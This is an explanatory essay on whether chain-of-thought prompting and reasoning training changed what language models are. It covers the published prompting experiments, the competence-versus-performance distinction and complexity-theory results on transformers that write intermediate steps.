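# Whether visible reasoning changed language models or only our view of them

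## The dispute and what might have changed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to produce a chatbot's whole reply. From 2022, researchers prompted LLMs to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. From 2024, companies also trained models to write long chains of thought, mostly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. These models are called reasoning models, and they solve problems in mathematics, programming and planning that earlier language models failed to solve.

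Some people who build and study language models think that written reasoning turned them into a different kind of system. Others think that the models stayed the same and that their critics had underrated them.

### Two claims, a year apart

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented results for its reasoning model o3, including a very high score on a set of visual puzzles named ARC-AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, wrote the same day that he was not sure o3 "even qualifies as an LLM any more", because it seemed to be doing much more than next-token prediction. He had just quoted François Chollet, a co-founder of the prize behind the puzzles. Chollet, who said he was speculating, suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while a second model scores them. Willison's doubt therefore rested on a guess about a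 design OpenAI had not published. The doubt seems not to have lasted, since a topic page on his blog, with posts from 2025, describes o3's family as LLMs whose performance is improved by using more tokens.

The opposite claim came from Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, who blogs as antirez. His year-end post appeared on the forum Hacker News on 20 December 2025, according to hapticpaper's *Reflections on AI at the End of 2025* (2025). He was writing about people who had once called language models very limited but later changed their minds, explaining that chain of thought had made the models a different thing. "They are lying," he wrote. In his view, the architecture and the next-token target are the same, and the chain of thought is itself generated one token at a time, like any other text.

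He named nobody. The closest published work to the view he attacks is *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The three, planning researchers at Arizona State University, had argued for years that language models retrieve approximate answers and do not reason. They tested models on 600 puzzles about stacking three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model they ran solved 62.6% of the puzzles, and none reached 5% when the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unrelated words. A preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The researchers concluded that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". OpenAI had encouraged this reading when it named the model, announcing that it was "resetting the counter back to 1".

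The scores show that something improved a great deal, but not what, and on longer puzzles, which need at least 20 moves, the same model scored only 23.63%. Valmeekam and colleagues called the architecture "unknown" and guessed that o1 was a modified version of an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with reinforcement learning used to steer its chains of thought. If they were right, the architecture may not have changed at all. A position paper from the following spring, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), which cites later work by Kambhampati and Valmeekam, takes a more sober view of "so-called 'reasoning models'". It attributes them to extra computation at the time of answering and further training on attempts that ended in verified solutions, neither of which requires a new architecture.

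None of this looks like lying. The Arizona researchers wrote within about a week of o1's release and said when they were guessing. Sanfilippo offers no evidence about anyone's motives, and evidence can settle only the technical part of his claim. Judging that part requires knowing how a language model produces text.

### From probabilities to text

Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, gives the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". A trained network assigns a high probability to "deserved" or "expected" as the next word and a very low one to "grapes". It assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

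The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". If three tokens in a row have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each given what precedes it, the three together have probability 0.18. The formula is a plain fact about probability and holds for any source of text. What makes it a language model, as Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out, is that one network with one set of weights supplies every factor on the right. In principle each position in the text could have weights of its own, but that would mean storing thousands of models and finding enough data to train each.

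To generate text, a program runs the network to get probabilities for the next token. It then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end or reaches its token limit. Each step changes only the text, not the weights.

A school problem that Mitchell reproduces, given here without a distracting detail, shows what written steps do. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? The answer is 190. If the model has to answer at once, it must produce the token "190" in a single run of the network on the question alone. If it first writes "2 × 44 = 88. 44 + 58 = 102. 102 + 88 =", it then only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. If each number and sign counts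 as one token, reaching the answer this way takes seventeen runs of the network instead of one.

Suppose the network gives "190" a probability of 0.3 straight after the question. Suppose also that it gets each of the three small calculations right with probability 0.95, and that any error makes the final answer wrong. Writing out the calculations then succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, using the same weights.

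More generally, with q for the question, c for a chain of thought and a for the answer, the chance of reaching a by way of written steps is

P(a, after steps) = Σ P(c | q) · P(a | q, c)

where the sum runs over all the chains that the model might write. There are two ways to raise it. Good chains can become likelier, or the right answer can become likelier once a given chain stands in the text. Sanfilippo's own explanation of why chain of thought helps fits this well. He describes it as a kind of internal search, which brings relevant information into the text where later tokens can depend on it, and adds that reinforcement learning teaches the model to place tokens so that they lead to a useful reply. The second half of that explanation describes a change to the weights, so even he does not think that everything stayed the same.

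### What "the model" refers to

Much of the quarrel comes from the word "model", which people use for at least five things.

One thing that might have changed is the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and operations. Sanfilippo's claim is strong when the design is public, but outsiders can only infer the design when a company keeps it secret, as OpenAI did with o1.

The weights might also have changed. These are the numbers inside a network that determine its output, and two networks with the same architecture can differ in all of them. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that later training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter to an untouched core. Two variants of one base model can therefore behave quite differently.

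People also identify a model with its training objective, as in the phrase "just a next-token predictor". Boris the Brave (2026) points out in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* that the phrase describes only the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the token that came next in an existing text. Reasoning models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own attempts and an automatic check rewards those that end in a correct answer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RLVR as the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because RLVR has no existing text to match, "the same next token target" is accurate only in the sense that the network still outputs one token at a time, not as a description of what training rewards.

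Downes (2026) relays a comparison by Garrin McGoldrick that separates the two senses. In it, one chess program predicts the move a grandmaster would play, while another picks the move most likely to win and has learned partly from its own games. Both output a single next move, but McGoldrick finds it strange to call the second a next-move predictor. The comparison omits, however, that a reasoning model usually starts as a next-token predictor and is then trained further, so the original objective has shaped most of what is in its weights.

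A training objective may not reveal much about how a network works. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls the stress on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels". His example is a study at Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The task is purely next-token prediction, yet the researchers found that the network encodes positions along the line as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Training for prediction produced that mechanism, but nobody could have inferred it from the objective. A network still trained to predict the next token may therefore work in complex ways, and a new objective may not have changed its inner workings very much.

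The running system, which consists of the weights, the prompt, the loop, the token budget and any tools, might also have changed. Lin reports that GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not," he writes. That range covers several models, so a second result he cites offers a cleaner comparison. GPT-4's factual accuracy on a set of questions improved by between 32.6 and 49.0% when a program put search results into its prompt. Like search results, written reasoning steps enter the text on which later tokens depend, but the model itself produces them.

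The last meaning, what the model can do, is the one most people care about and the hardest to pin down. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (the quotation marks are theirs). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the probability that the model solves a given problem within a given computing budget, and sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above the upper one, the model solves the problem reliably. Between the two, the model sometimes solves the problem but often fails.

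The two main ways of getting written reasoning from a model affect these five things differently.

| Meaning of "the model" | Same model, asked to write steps | Model after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Same | Same, unless the developer also redesigned it |
| Weights | Same | Changed |
| Training objective | Same, since no training takes place | Changed: a reward for correct answers follows next-token prediction |
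| Running system | Changed: new prompt, longer text, more runs of the network | Changed: new weights and usually a much longer text |
| What it can do | Depends on whether an immediate answer counts as a real try | Depends on what chance of success counts as an ability |

### Four possible findings

For any particular case, the evidence can point to one of four findings:

- Only the observers' estimate changed. The same weights, run in the same way, could already do the task, and people had not tested it or had misread the results.
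- The running system changed and the weights did not. A new prompt, a larger token budget or a tool made the difference.
- The weights changed, but training only made existing behaviour likelier.
- Training added an ability that the model did not have before.

The first two are fairly easy to tell apart, because an experimenter can keep the weights fixed and vary the prompt or the budget. It is much harder to tell a new ability from an old behaviour that has become more likely. According to *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), growing evidence supports a "latent-capability view", on which base models may already contain much of the machinery for reasoning and later training mainly activates or stabilises it. But "already contain" needs a probability threshold. A network of the usual design gives every token a probability above zero, so by the product formula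 it also gives every possible text a probability above zero, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Without a threshold for how probable a right answer must be, every right answer would count as already present, and training could never add anything.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats a base model's chance of solving a problem as zero if it falls below a lower threshold, but intermediate chances are still open to argument. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, and nine times in ten after RLVR. Someone who sampled the base model 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one correct solution, and could fairly say that training made an existing behaviour more likely. But for a user who asks once and cannot check the answer, only the trained model is useful. Both descriptions are correct. If the base model's chance had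 been one in a trillion, the first description would still be technically true, but sampling the base model for a correct solution would be of no practical use.

The kiwi problem can similarly be described in two ways, although it involves no training. Suppose a tester sees the model fail to answer immediately and concludes that it can't do the sum. If the model then reaches 190 by writing out steps, the tester has learned something that was already true of the weights, at least if a real attempt includes writing things down. Someone who counts the prompt and the loop as part of the model would say that the system changed. I think the first description is right for the weights and the second for the system a person actually uses, and the two are compatible.

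Willison and Sanfilippo were likewise talking about different things. Willison's doubt was about the running system. If OpenAI had wrapped a language model in a search, with a second model scoring the results, then "LLM" would name only one part of o3, whatever that part's architecture. Sanfilippo wrote about the network's architecture and how it produces text, which can both stay the same while the weights, the training objective and the surrounding program change.

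## Asking a model to think step by step

Between 2020 and 2022, users and researchers found that prompting language models to write out the steps let them solve many problems they usually failed. The most relevant experiments involved no training and varied only the prompt, so any change in the scores must come from how people used the models.

### From forum posts to measured effects

Some early finds came from hobbyists playing with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, though their reports were anecdotes about single conversations. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists posts from that year on the forum 4chan, including a screenshot of GPT-3 doing arithmetic inside a scene from a visual novel. In another entry, a user reports that having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses helped.

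In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving an answer. To work out −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, for example, the model first writes the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. Most of their experiments trained models on such texts, which changes the weights, but two changed only the prompt. With four worked examples in front of each new problem, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 20.1% of the polynomials correctly, against 8.8% when it answered directly. When the model had to predict the output of short computer programs, its score rose from 11% to 26.5% with the scratchpad. However, the researchers had relaxed the marking for the 26.5% score because the model kept recording its result under the wrong variable name. Under the original rule, it would have scored about zero.

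The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes scratchpads, which store results for later steps to reuse, from chains of thought, which just list results in order. The difference matters little here because both put extra tokens between the question and the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote the steps in everyday language and did no training. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put the same eight solved problems before every new question. In the control condition, each solved problem had only a question and an answer. In the other condition, it also had a few sentences of working: Roger starts with 5 tennis balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, the score of Google's PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The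 previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and combined with a second model that checked its answers. On problems that needed only one operation, PaLM scored 94.1% in both conditions.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether something other than the steps could explain the gain. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that showed the working. It scored 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the working, and 6.1% when the working came after the answer. For this model, the steps had to have content and come before the answer to improve the score.

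In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. They placed the words "Let's think step by step" after the question, where the answer would begin, and let the model continue. A program then put the model's text back into the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model finished the sentence. In the control condition, a similar phrase came straight after the question. As Kojima and colleagues note, Reynolds and McDonell had shown in 2021 that a similar sentence helped with a simple arithmetic problem, but had not measured its effect across tasks.

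The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each change of prompt. MultiArith is another set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and text-davinci-002 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. Codex is OpenAI's model for writing code, and UL2 is a smaller Google model. The numbers after some model names are network sizes in billions of weights.

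| Model | GSM8K, worked examples (Wei and colleagues) | MultiArith, worked examples (Wei and colleagues) | GSM8K, bare phrase (Kojima and colleagues) | MultiArith, bare phrase (Kojima and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 10.4 → 40.7 | 17.7 → 78.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 12.5 → 43.0 | 25.5 → 66.1 |
| Codex | 19.7 → 63.1 | 44.0 → 96.2 | – | – |
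| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 → 14.3 | 7.6 → 44.9 | – | – |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 → 4.4 | 5.0 → 10.7 | – | – |

Not every reported gain is this solid. One of Kojima and colleagues' tasks was to say whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each either flipped it or left it alone. Step-by-step prompting raised text-davinci-002's score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.8% probably reflects how the program extracted the answers more than how well the model followed the coin. With the plainer answer prompt "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% without step-by-step prompting and 87.8% with it. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts, step-by-step prompting raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording but lowered it slightly, from 54.3% to 52.3%, with the other. The arithmetic gains hold under both wordings.

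### Step-by-step answers without an instruction

Adding even a five-word phrase to a prompt is a human intervention. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for step-by-step answers that a model would produce without such a phrase. They worked mainly with base models, which have learned only to predict text, and gave them only the question, placed between the labels "Q:" and "A:".

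Normally a program that always takes the likeliest token produces one answer. Wang and Zhou took the ten likeliest first tokens, began a separate answer with each, and from the second token onwards always picked the likeliest. To choose among the ten answers, they measured how confident the model was in the final result:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The sum runs over the n tokens of the final result, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position. Suppose the result is "64". If the network gives "6" a probability of 0.95 and the second most likely token 0.03, and then gives "4" 0.90 and the second most likely token 0.05, Δ is (0.92 + 0.85)/2, or 0.885. The program returns the answer with the highest Δ, without using the correct answer to choose it.

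One of the questions was how much Kylar pays for 16 glasses at $5 each if every second glass costs 60% of that price. The right answer is $64. PaLM-2 answered $60.00, with a Δ of 0.029, when it started from its most likely first token. When it started from the tenth most likely token, it first explained how to calculate the price, then worked through the steps and reached $64, with a Δ of 0.994.

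On all of GSM8K, this method raised the score of the large version of PaLM-2 from 34.8% to 63.2%, and that of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, from 9.9% to 25.1%. Wang and Zhou read the answers to the first 100 questions and found that 88% of those with the highest Δ contained written steps. On these questions, PaLM-2 scored 44% in the ordinary way, 72% when the program chose the answer by Δ, and 37% when it chose the answer with the highest overall probability.

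These results show that PaLM-2 was unlikely to start a good chain of reasoning, but very likely to give the right answer once it had one. Random sampling did not solve the problem, because the first token hardly varied. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers gave 40.6% accuracy. The phrase "Let's think step by step" brought PaLM-2 to 75.1%, higher than the search over first tokens did, but brought Mistral-7B only to 17.5%, lower than the search did.

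The method worked best on easy problems. PaLM-2's score on tracking a coin through two possible flips rose from 70% to 94%. With four flips, it rose only from 48% to 55%, which is close to guessing. Wang and Zhou found far fewer correct chains among the ten answers when a solution took three or more steps than when it took one or two. In longer problems the model often lost track of the coin's state, and in nested arithmetic it tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. So the evidence that base models already had usable chains of thought is strong for school arithmetic and simple questions of fact, but weak for longer artificial puzzles.

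### What the unchanged weights could do

Before 2022, researchers had found that even very large language models did poorly on problems with several steps, and that making them larger helped little. Wei and colleagues concluded from their results that ordinary prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what a model can do.

On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% with the usual prompt and 78.7% with five more words in the prompt. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the network could not do such sums. As with the kiwi problem, that conclusion would have been wrong about what the weights could do, but right about how the model did when it answered at once and about what people got from it by asking that way.

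In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. For example, English speakers know the grammar of long nested sentences but get lost in them because they run out of working memory.

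Researchers can tell a failure of performance from a lack of competence by removing a possible obstacle and testing again. Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them puppet shows, infants stare longer at objects that float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He still failed to learn its grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence.

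Room to write out steps revealed an ability in the large models, as the puppet show did in infants. Small models look more like Nim. Wei and colleagues found that their steps were fluent but illogical. With the same eight worked examples, a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K.

The comparison with infants only partly holds. An infant's clumsy hands are separate from what it knows about gravity. Part of the obstacle for language models was also external, since Kojima and colleagues' control prompt asked for the answer immediately and left no room for steps. But Wang and Zhou left room for steps, and the base models still tended to answer at once, so in that case the obstacle was in the weights. If knowing when to work something out is part of the ability to reason, then these models lacked part of that ability.

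Firestone also applies the idea to a case where it becomes too broad for this dispute. Many image classifiers relied on texture and ignored shape, so they labeled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. After researchers trained such networks on pictures whose texture didn't help identify the object, the networks relied on shape. Firestone takes this to mean that they could have done so all along. But the training changed their weights. If that counts as removing an obstacle, then every ability that training can produce was there from the beginning. For the idea to be useful in this dispute, competence has to mean what one fixed set of weights can do.

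In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights. They treat the rule for picking tokens, and any text a developer inserts before the user's message, as background conditions of the test. On this account, "Let's think step by step" and the search over first tokens are two ways of testing the same model, and a bad result under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks the capability. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it, which explains how the old verdict could be wrong about text-davinci-002's capabilities but right about what its users could do with it.

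Their definition, however, requires reliable success. With the phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 40.7% on GSM8K. Because the program always picked the most likely token, rerunning it would give the same answers, so the model reliably solved about two-fifths of the problems rather than having a 40.7% chance on each. Nothing in this experiment contradicts the verdict that it could not solve the other three-fifths.

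### How much the prompt supplies

A prompt can contain the answer, so if every prompt were a fair test, a model would count as able to do anything. A critic can therefore object that a helpful enough prompt supplies an ability rather than revealing it.

The objection has some force against worked examples. When Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, they acknowledged that the examples in the prompt contained the complete method, so the model only had to repeat it with new letters. Two of them could not write worked examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that let the model do it perfectly. It would be odd to give the model all the credit for that success. Kojima and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered greatly in arithmetic too. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 88.2% with worked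 arithmetic problems but only 27.0% with worked examples from a test of common sense.

Yet a complete method was not enough by itself, since small models given the same examples failed at joining letters. The largest PaLM, given examples with only two-word names, joined the letters correctly for 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, so it was doing more than copying a pattern of fixed length.

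The objection is much weaker against "Let's think step by step". The phrase is the same after every question, so it can't indicate whether the answer to a particular problem is 64 or 190. That information has to come from the question and the weights. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. Even if they had chosen the best one by looking at the scores, their choice could have added at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about all the answers combined, less than the roughly 10 bits needed to specify a single answer drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 1,000.

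The phrase does hint at a method, which is to write out steps before answering. The scores with other phrases fit this. The model scored 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically" and 57.5% with "Let's think". It scored 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", both close to its 17.7% with no added phrase. Wang and Zhou found chains of thought without giving any hint, which mostly answers the objection that the model needed one, although they had to use a search and a selection rule of their own design.

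How much a prompt helps also depends on the model that receives it. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) proposes a way to measure a prompt's value to a particular model, and applies it to the first step of a correct solution. The step had a clearly positive value in only six of twelve problems. If giving a model correct reasoning often makes no clear difference, then a prompt does not supply an ability that every model can use.

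### What the phrase adds now

The phrase made such a difference in 2022 because models seldom began with steps unless something led them to. Developers have since trained them to do so, and Wang and Zhou's comparison of two versions of Mistral-7B shows an early stage of this change. Answering in the ordinary way, the base model scored 9.9% on GSM8K and the version trained to follow instructions scored 31.2%. The search over first tokens added 15.2 points to the base model's score but only 7.0 to the trained version's. Wang and Zhou attribute this to training on many step-by-step answers, which makes such answers rank higher among the model's likeliest outputs. The shift was far from complete, since the search still added 28.7 points to the trained version's score on MultiArith.

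By 2024 the phrase could be useless on some tasks. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compares GPT-4's ratings of robots' behaviour with people's. When the researchers added the phrase in one experiment, GPT-4 sometimes reasoned before giving its rating, but at other times it gave its reasons afterwards or not at all. A firmer instruction made it reason first, but the correlation between its ratings and people's was then 0.15 lower than without any prompt to reason.

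The kind of task probably explains part of this. Kojima and colleagues had already found no gain on commonsense questions, and Gwern's directory lists a 2024 paper by Sprague and colleagues whose title says that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Because the gain varies, *Token Signature* (2025) tries to use a model's token probabilities to predict when a chain of thought will improve its answers.

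The phrase "think step by step" has lost most of its purpose with reasoning models. Researchers are now looking for ways to shorten these models' chains of thought. The method in *DoubtLess* (2026) mostly removes tokens that come after the answer, right or wrong, has appeared in the chain.

None of these results shows how much the phrase still helps a model in 2026. The effect is probably small for a reasoning model, which would write out steps with or without the phrase. The steps themselves could still matter. To measure their contribution, a tester would have to stop the model from writing them, which is the reverse of what Kojima and colleagues did.

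## What written steps let a fixed network compute

A language model that has to answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation, however hard the question is. Amii's *Chain of Thought Explained* (2026), an introduction from a Canadian AI institute, describes the limit as a set number of mathematical operations for each predicted word. Writing intermediate steps raises the total without changing the model's weights. Theorists have worked out which kinds of problem this lets a model solve, and their results are the best argument that a model with room to write is a different kind of system from the same model without it.

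### Layers and tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers with the same structure. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each layer then computes a new vector for every position. An operation called attention takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it, and a small network transforms the result. If h(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, then

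h(i, ℓ) = Fℓ( h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1) )

where Fℓ stands for the operations of layer ℓ with its weights.

Every vector on the right comes from the layer below, so the hardware can compute all positions in a layer at the same time. This makes transformers quick to train, but the same structure limits how many operations can build on one another. A longer question adds work within each layer, but a 60-layer network still computes only 60 layers in sequence, whether the question has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

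A written token extends the chain. After the top layer produces its probabilities, the program picks a token and feeds it into the bottom layer, so all 60 layers can work on it. With L layers and T written tokens, the chain can have up to L × (T + 1) links. For 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 60,000 links instead of 60.

### Five cups

Suppose someone lines up five cups, labelled A to E, and swaps two at a time, and the task is to give the final order. The cups can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so anyone following along has to remember only which of those is the current one. Mathematicians call this composing permutations of five elements, and it is one of the main examples in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

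A model with room to write can give each swap its own line:

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

To write each new line, the network needs only the previous line and the next swap in the question. Finding these and exchanging two letters takes the same number of layers however many swaps there are. A network with enough layers to write one line can therefore write a million, and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

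In a single pass, the network can't work through the swaps line by line, because as the list grows, this would soon take more sequential steps than the network has layers. It could instead merge the swaps in pairs, combining the first two into one rearrangement of the cups, the next two into another, and so on. These mergers don't depend on each other's results, so one round of parallel work turns 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements. The next round leaves 250, and after ten rounds there is only one. In general, n swaps take about log₂ n rounds, so a million swaps take 20.

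The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the network has a fixed number of layers. If each round took three layers, a 60-layer network would run out of layers at about a million swaps. Nobody knows a method that needs the same number of rounds for any number of swaps, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. Such methods exist for four cups or fewer, because the rearrangements of so few objects have a simpler algebraic structure.

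Each written line is also a chance to make a mistake. A network that gets each line right with probability 0.999 gets all of 1,000 lines right only about 37% of the time. To reach 90%, its error rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 lines.

### What the theorems state

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length n of the input. They compare transformers with circuits of logic gates because both pass data through a series of layers. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Depth is the longest path from input to output. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use MAJORITY gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

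A transformer that writes no steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and connects the circuits in order. The number of layers is constant, so the total depth is too. The circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention averages n numbers. This limit holds for every choice of weights, so training cannot remove it.

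Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written tokens add. Let CoT(t(n)) be the class of problems that some transformer can solve if it writes t(n) tokens before answering an input of length n. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

and that, apart from logarithmic factors, CoT(t(n)) also lies within TIME(t(n)² + n²). TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine can solve with the given number of steps or amount of memory. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, in which a fixed set of rules reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. The left-hand side means that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of such a machine. The other bounds mean that t tokens cannot do much more than that.

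The proof of the left-hand side uses the text as the tape. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and which way it moved along the tape. The transformer can't overwrite old tokens, so it has to compute which symbol is at the machine's current position. It adds up all the moves so far to get that position, finds the last previous step at that position, and reads the symbol written then.

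Attention has difficulty matching places because it computes averages, not sums. If the moves add up to 3 at step 8 and again at step 20, attention gives 3/8 and 3/20, which differ even though the place is the same. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector. It produces the same vector, (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, from the pairs (3/8, 1/8) and (3/20, 1/20). Attention can then find the match, because two such vectors have an inner product of 1 only when the places are the same.

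The number of tokens matters a great deal:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding numbers modulo 2 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No known gain |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Five cups |
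| Proportional to n² | Some further problems on networks of connections | Whether one-way roads lead from one town to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about ten, so ten words of working would not be enough for problems of this kind. The amount of writing has to grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal had placed transformers with logarithmically many steps in a somewhat larger class than TC⁰. The tighter limit in the table comes from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

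In a companion result, Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can compute, roughly by writing down the value of one gate after another. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues with showing earlier, in 2023, that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one.

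The two main theorems each let one quantity grow with log n, so neither is about a completely fixed network. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the weights the same for all inputs but let the number of bits in each calculation grow, while Li and colleagues fix the number of bits but let the vectors get longer. This growth is small in practice, since log₂ of a million is only about 20.

### What depends on unproved conjectures

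Merrill and Sabharwal's guarantee also assumes a slightly idealised transformer. Each attention operation must weight the positions it uses equally and ignore all the others, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. A position must not attend to itself, and the network must be able to normalise part of a vector separately. The limits hold without these assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with real-valued attention weights can simulate any Turing machine if they may write without limit, so the first assumption does not seem essential.

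A deeper uncertainty concerns the complexity classes. Written steps add power only if the classes they reach are larger than TC⁰, and theorists know only that

TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

NC¹ allows depth to grow with log n, as in the pairwise merging of swaps. L contains problems that can be solved with very little memory, and NL also allows the machine to guess correctly. Following five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a constant-depth method for it would make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal. Nobody had proved any two of these five classes different by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that even TC⁰ = P was still possible.

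AI systems then solved a long list of problems in complexity theory within a few months. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. From these, Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) highlights a proof that random choices do not let programs with logarithmic memory solve more problems. That result shows that classes around L are equal, but it does not settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, has no theoretical computer science heading that mentions a separation of the two.

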